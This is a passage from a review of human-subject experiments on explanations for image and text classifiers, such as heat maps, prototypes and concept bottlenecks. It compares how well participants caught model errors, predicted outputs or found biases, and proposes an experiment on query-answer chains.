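Removing parts could also show whether each answer comes from the part it names, which is much harder to test on CUB photographs. For example, an experimenter could remove the beak and check whether the network changes its answer about the tail. Comparing an answering network trained on the parts visible in each image with one trained on the typical parts of each species, as in the CUB experiments, would show how far species-level labels cause such changes.

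## What people can do with each kind of explanation

FunnyBirds measures how well an explanation matches a network, but not whether people can use it. People may misread an accurate explanation or believe an inaccurate one, and finding out how often requires experiments with participants. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 such experiments through a crowd-work website, with 50 people in each. They tested post-hoc Grad-CAM heat maps and three by-design models: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether the photograph contains something similar to a stored patch of a training image.

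### Trust in wrong predictions

In the first task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about birds. The table gives the percentage of predictions that participants believed.

| Explanation and dataset | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
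|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every row. An explanation that helped them notice errors would produce a large difference between the two columns. On birds, BagNet and ProtoPNet did better than Grad-CAM by this measure, but on ImageNet Grad-CAM did better than BagNet. The models also make different mistakes, some of which look more plausible than others, so the differences don't depend on the explanations alone.

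In the second task, participants saw four candidate predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the one they thought the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation and dataset | Found the correct label, model right | Found the correct label, model wrong | Found the model's choice, model right | Found the model's choice, model wrong |
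|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When the model was wrong, people's accuracy was close to chance, and this is when they most need help. The BagNet results are the most surprising. BagNet predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the reddest of four maps, yet on birds they did so half the time when the model was right and 30 percent of the time when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes evidently look much alike. BagNet had the highest overall score of the by-design models on FunnyBirds, but people identified its prediction from its maps less often than they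 identified an ordinary network's from Grad-CAM.

ProtoTree is the closest of the four to a chain of questions, and people did worst with it on birds. They could follow the logic of a decision tree, answering 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple example correctly. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06). Questions in words may be easier to judge than patches, because a patch doesn't show which of its properties the model is comparing.

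Kim and colleagues hid the class names, so a group without explanations could only have guessed. They therefore compared their results with guessing, and their experiments can't show how much an explanation adds to a label alone. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that they sorted the prototypes by class and hid the model's similarity scores, although many such models don't work that way. This may have made ProtoPNet harder to use. However, they simplified ProtoTree, whose decisions can take ten steps, by showing only the last two, because the full version overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

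### Predicting what a model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) included the missing control group, people who saw no attribution maps. All 1,150 participants studied five images with a model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for seven new images, and did this three times. Those outside the control group also saw an attribution map with each training image, but nobody saw maps during the tests. A map could therefore help only by teaching people something about the model that carried over to new images.

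One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart. The third was an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky/wolf and fox tasks, the model had misclassified half the images, so recognizing the animals gave participants no advantage. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, with significant improvements in bold. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and occlusion covers one area at a time.

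| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

These results are the best evidence here that attribution maps can be useful, although no map helped with the foxes. In the last round, people predicted the husky model's output correctly 84 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 63 percent of the time without a map. The map that ignored the model didn't help, so the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

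Colin and colleagues also compared these results with a deletion test of faithfulness, and found that the more faithful methods were not more useful. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though six methods on three tasks are too few to establish that. The result is still a reason not to choose an explanation for users by its deletion score.

Their explanation for the failure is that a map shows which part of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. If the evidence for both foxes is in the ears, highlighting the ears doesn't help people tell them apart. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The map of the flycatcher's belly had the same limitation, which is a good argument for explanations that name a property.

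*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure with 465 participants to test three post-hoc methods that explain a network through visual concepts: two older methods, ACE and CRAFT, and the paper's own, also called VisionLogic. VisionLogic looks for image regions that, when blurred, switch off an internal feature that contributed to the prediction.

| Explanation shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
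|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Saliency map (control) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation only for the huskies and wolves. For the otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT. Again, no method helped with the foxes, although people without explanations were already right 84 to 89 percent of the time on this version of the task, which left little room for improvement.

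The study doesn't show that concepts are more useful than heat maps. Grad-CAM had scored 1.34 on a similar husky task, but Geng and colleagues didn't include it. They call their control a "bottom-up" saliency map. Colin and colleagues used that term for the map that ignores the model, but Geng and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the plain gradient map, so it is unclear whether the control explained the model at all. VisionLogic also highlights regions without naming them, so it only partly explains what the model sees.

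### Finding a model's biases

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They made colour and block shape correlate with the species, and checked how much each attribute influenced the trained network. Participants then had to say which of five attributes influenced its predictions. The correct answers were leg position, colour and block shape, but not background or posture.

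One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output, with no other explanation. A second saw counterfactuals, which are images altered step by step to change the network's output. A third saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, each shown as highlighted regions in example images. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed the answers of 192 of the 240 participants, excluding those who had clearly misunderstood the task or copied their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50.

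| Explanation | All | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Plain grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall. They helped people find the colour bias, but they also altered the background slightly, and some participants concluded that the background mattered. With the concepts, participants did worse than guessing on every attribute. One participant explained that legs couldn't be relevant because the highlighting always covered the whole animal.

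The results from Sixt and colleagues are strong evidence against explaining a model with highlighted regions when several properties occupy the same place, but weak evidence against question-based classifiers, whose queries name the property. "Is the animal blue?" separates colour from shape, which a highlighted region can't do. Sixt and colleagues had also designed the images to be difficult for such methods and expected the concepts to fail. Their most useful lesson for later experiments is that the control group should see ordinary examples of the model's predictions, because these can be hard to outperform.

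### How many concepts people can use

Explanations built from named concepts can be too long. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 people photographs of scenes and asked which of four classes a model had predicted. Three groups received explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", each with a weight for every class. Participants in these groups ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph, and the interface added up the weights. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead.

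| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts led to the model's prediction. Anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100 percent, so the concept groups lost about 36 points entirely because people misjudged what was in the picture. Participants shown 8 concepts scored higher than those shown example images, but the difference could easily be chance, since accuracy varied widely between participants.

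Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on what participants preferred. Given a choice of list lengths, 82 percent of participants wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent wanted 64. Longer lists took more time, and people missed more of the concepts in them, but accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. Nobody did the task with 64, so the experiment doesn't show where performance would start to fall.

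Information Pursuit's average chain of about 15 queries for birds is well within the limit, but its average of 199 for news headlines is about six times the limit. Checking the bird chain would take about 25 seconds at the pace of the 16-concept group. Checking the headline chain would take almost five minutes, even at the faster pace of the 32-concept group, for a text of two or three sentences. The answers in a chain are already filled in, so reading it without checking would be quicker, but the reader would have to trust the answers.

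### Decisions with and without concepts

People who understand a model don't necessarily make better decisions with it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions directly in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species appeared in photographs from the CUB dataset.

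The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The fourth could change the concepts and watch the label update. Everyone judged ten items, eight of which the model had labeled correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

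| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

This experiment has the soundest design of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here, because it separates the effect of the concepts from the effect of the label. Most of the improvement came from the label. Concepts added two to four points, and none of these differences was significant. A participant who always accepted the label would have scored 80 percent, nearly as much as the groups that were shown concepts.

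The abstract nevertheless reports that concept models can improve on "non-interpretable AI support". For the sparrows, this claim depends on excluding the 30 of 86 people who never changed a concept. The remaining participants scored 86 percent, which was barely significantly higher than the label-only group (p = 0.049). But people who change concepts may also be more careful observers, which could explain their higher score. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails. This makes self-selection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because care may matter more with unfamiliar birds.

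When the random groups are kept intact, the comparison favours concepts only on emails that the model misjudged, where an explanation should help. People with fixed concepts were right on 68 percent of these emails, against 55 percent for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The results for sparrows don't confirm this advantage. The published averages imply that on birds the model misclassified, people were right about 69 percent of the time without help, 55 percent with the label and 50 percent with fixed concepts. Rounding could shift each figure by four or five points, and none of the differences was significant. People with editable concepts scored 60 percent.

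The researchers conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult and the concepts are easy to see. Yet with all participants included, concepts were significantly better than the label only in the familiar task, which had the vaguer concepts. The researchers' conclusion would need to be tested in another experiment before anyone relied on it.

Their data on corrections matter more for question-based classifiers. Participants changed 33 percent of the bird concepts the model got wrong and only 5 percent of those it got right, so they could recognise some false answers, but they left two thirds of the false answers unchanged. For the emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. The bird photographs were also unusually favourable, because the researchers had picked images in which all six concepts were visible and had checked the labels by hand. Chains based on ordinary CUB labels lack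 both safeguards.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, came closer to combining concepts with saliency maps. They asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a concept bottleneck model. All 12 could edit the concepts, and one of the two groups also received saliency maps. The group with maps made 11 of the 93 edits. With so few participants, one or two active people could account for that difference. The study also had no group with maps alone, so it can't show which kind of explanation is better.

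In the same paper, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Concepts brought their moves closer to the model's advice, but didn't significantly improve their play. Furby and colleagues found that editing concepts often increased trust, and that this trust was sometimes misplaced. An explanation can therefore make people agree with a model more often without helping them recognise when it is wrong, as Kim and colleagues' first task also suggested.

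### What people say they prefer

Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answers were 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as naming birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. By that standard, the loss of about 6 points on birds in the 2022 Information Pursuit study would be acceptable, but the loss of 15 points on news headlines would not. The participants were willing to give up accuracy for explanations even though they had just struggled to identify wrong predictions with them. When they learned their scores, they lowered their ratings of how well they had understood the method.

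Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred concepts to heat maps and examples because concepts resemble human reasoning. In their own experiment, people took a third less time with examples than with even the shortest concept list, and were about as accurate.

Many recent papers on new methods measure only whether people like or recognise an explanation. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people which heat map gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". They could not know which pixels the network had used, so their choices mainly show which map matched their own idea of the object. *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses on how interpretable its concepts looked, with and without maps of where they appeared. *ConEx* asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. That task has a correct answer, but it tests whether people recognise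 the concept, not whether they understand how the model uses it.

*Clarity* (2026) used a more demanding task, in which people judged from a model's concepts alone whether its prediction was right. The display showed up to 70 concepts, coloured by whether they supported or opposed the prediction. The researchers used the judgements to check their own measure of interpretability, so the study compares concept models with each other.

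*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) presented heat maps, concepts and prototypes side by side. Mock-ups let the researchers control how difficult each explanation was to read. But the mock-ups didn't describe a working model, so the study can't show whether the explanations would help people predict a model's outputs or catch more of its errors.

### Query-answer chains

No published experiment appears to have given people the chains that Information Pursuit produces and measured what they could do with them. The closest work is *Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples* (2021), in which 40 people each played ten games with a model that tried to identify an image by asking them questions. They answered "yes", "no" or "N/A", and the model stopped when its uncertainty fell below a set level or after 20 questions. Their answers made the model better at identifying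 the image, so they could evidently understand the questions. But they weren't reading the chain to explain a prediction, and they supplied the answers themselves, whereas a network does this in most of the classifiers described here.

A chain of 15 named attributes is short enough to check, but many readers would probably miss a false answer, as most people did in the experiments on concepts, with only six concepts on the screen. All these experiments showed the concepts together as a list, so it is unknown whether the order of the questions helps.

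An experiment could test that directly with a single bird classifier. One group would see the 15 questions and their answers in order, with the species probabilities after each answer. A second group would see the same answers as an unordered list, and a third would see only the species name. Any advantage of the first group over the second would be due to the sequence, which distinguishes Information Pursuit from a short concept bottleneck.
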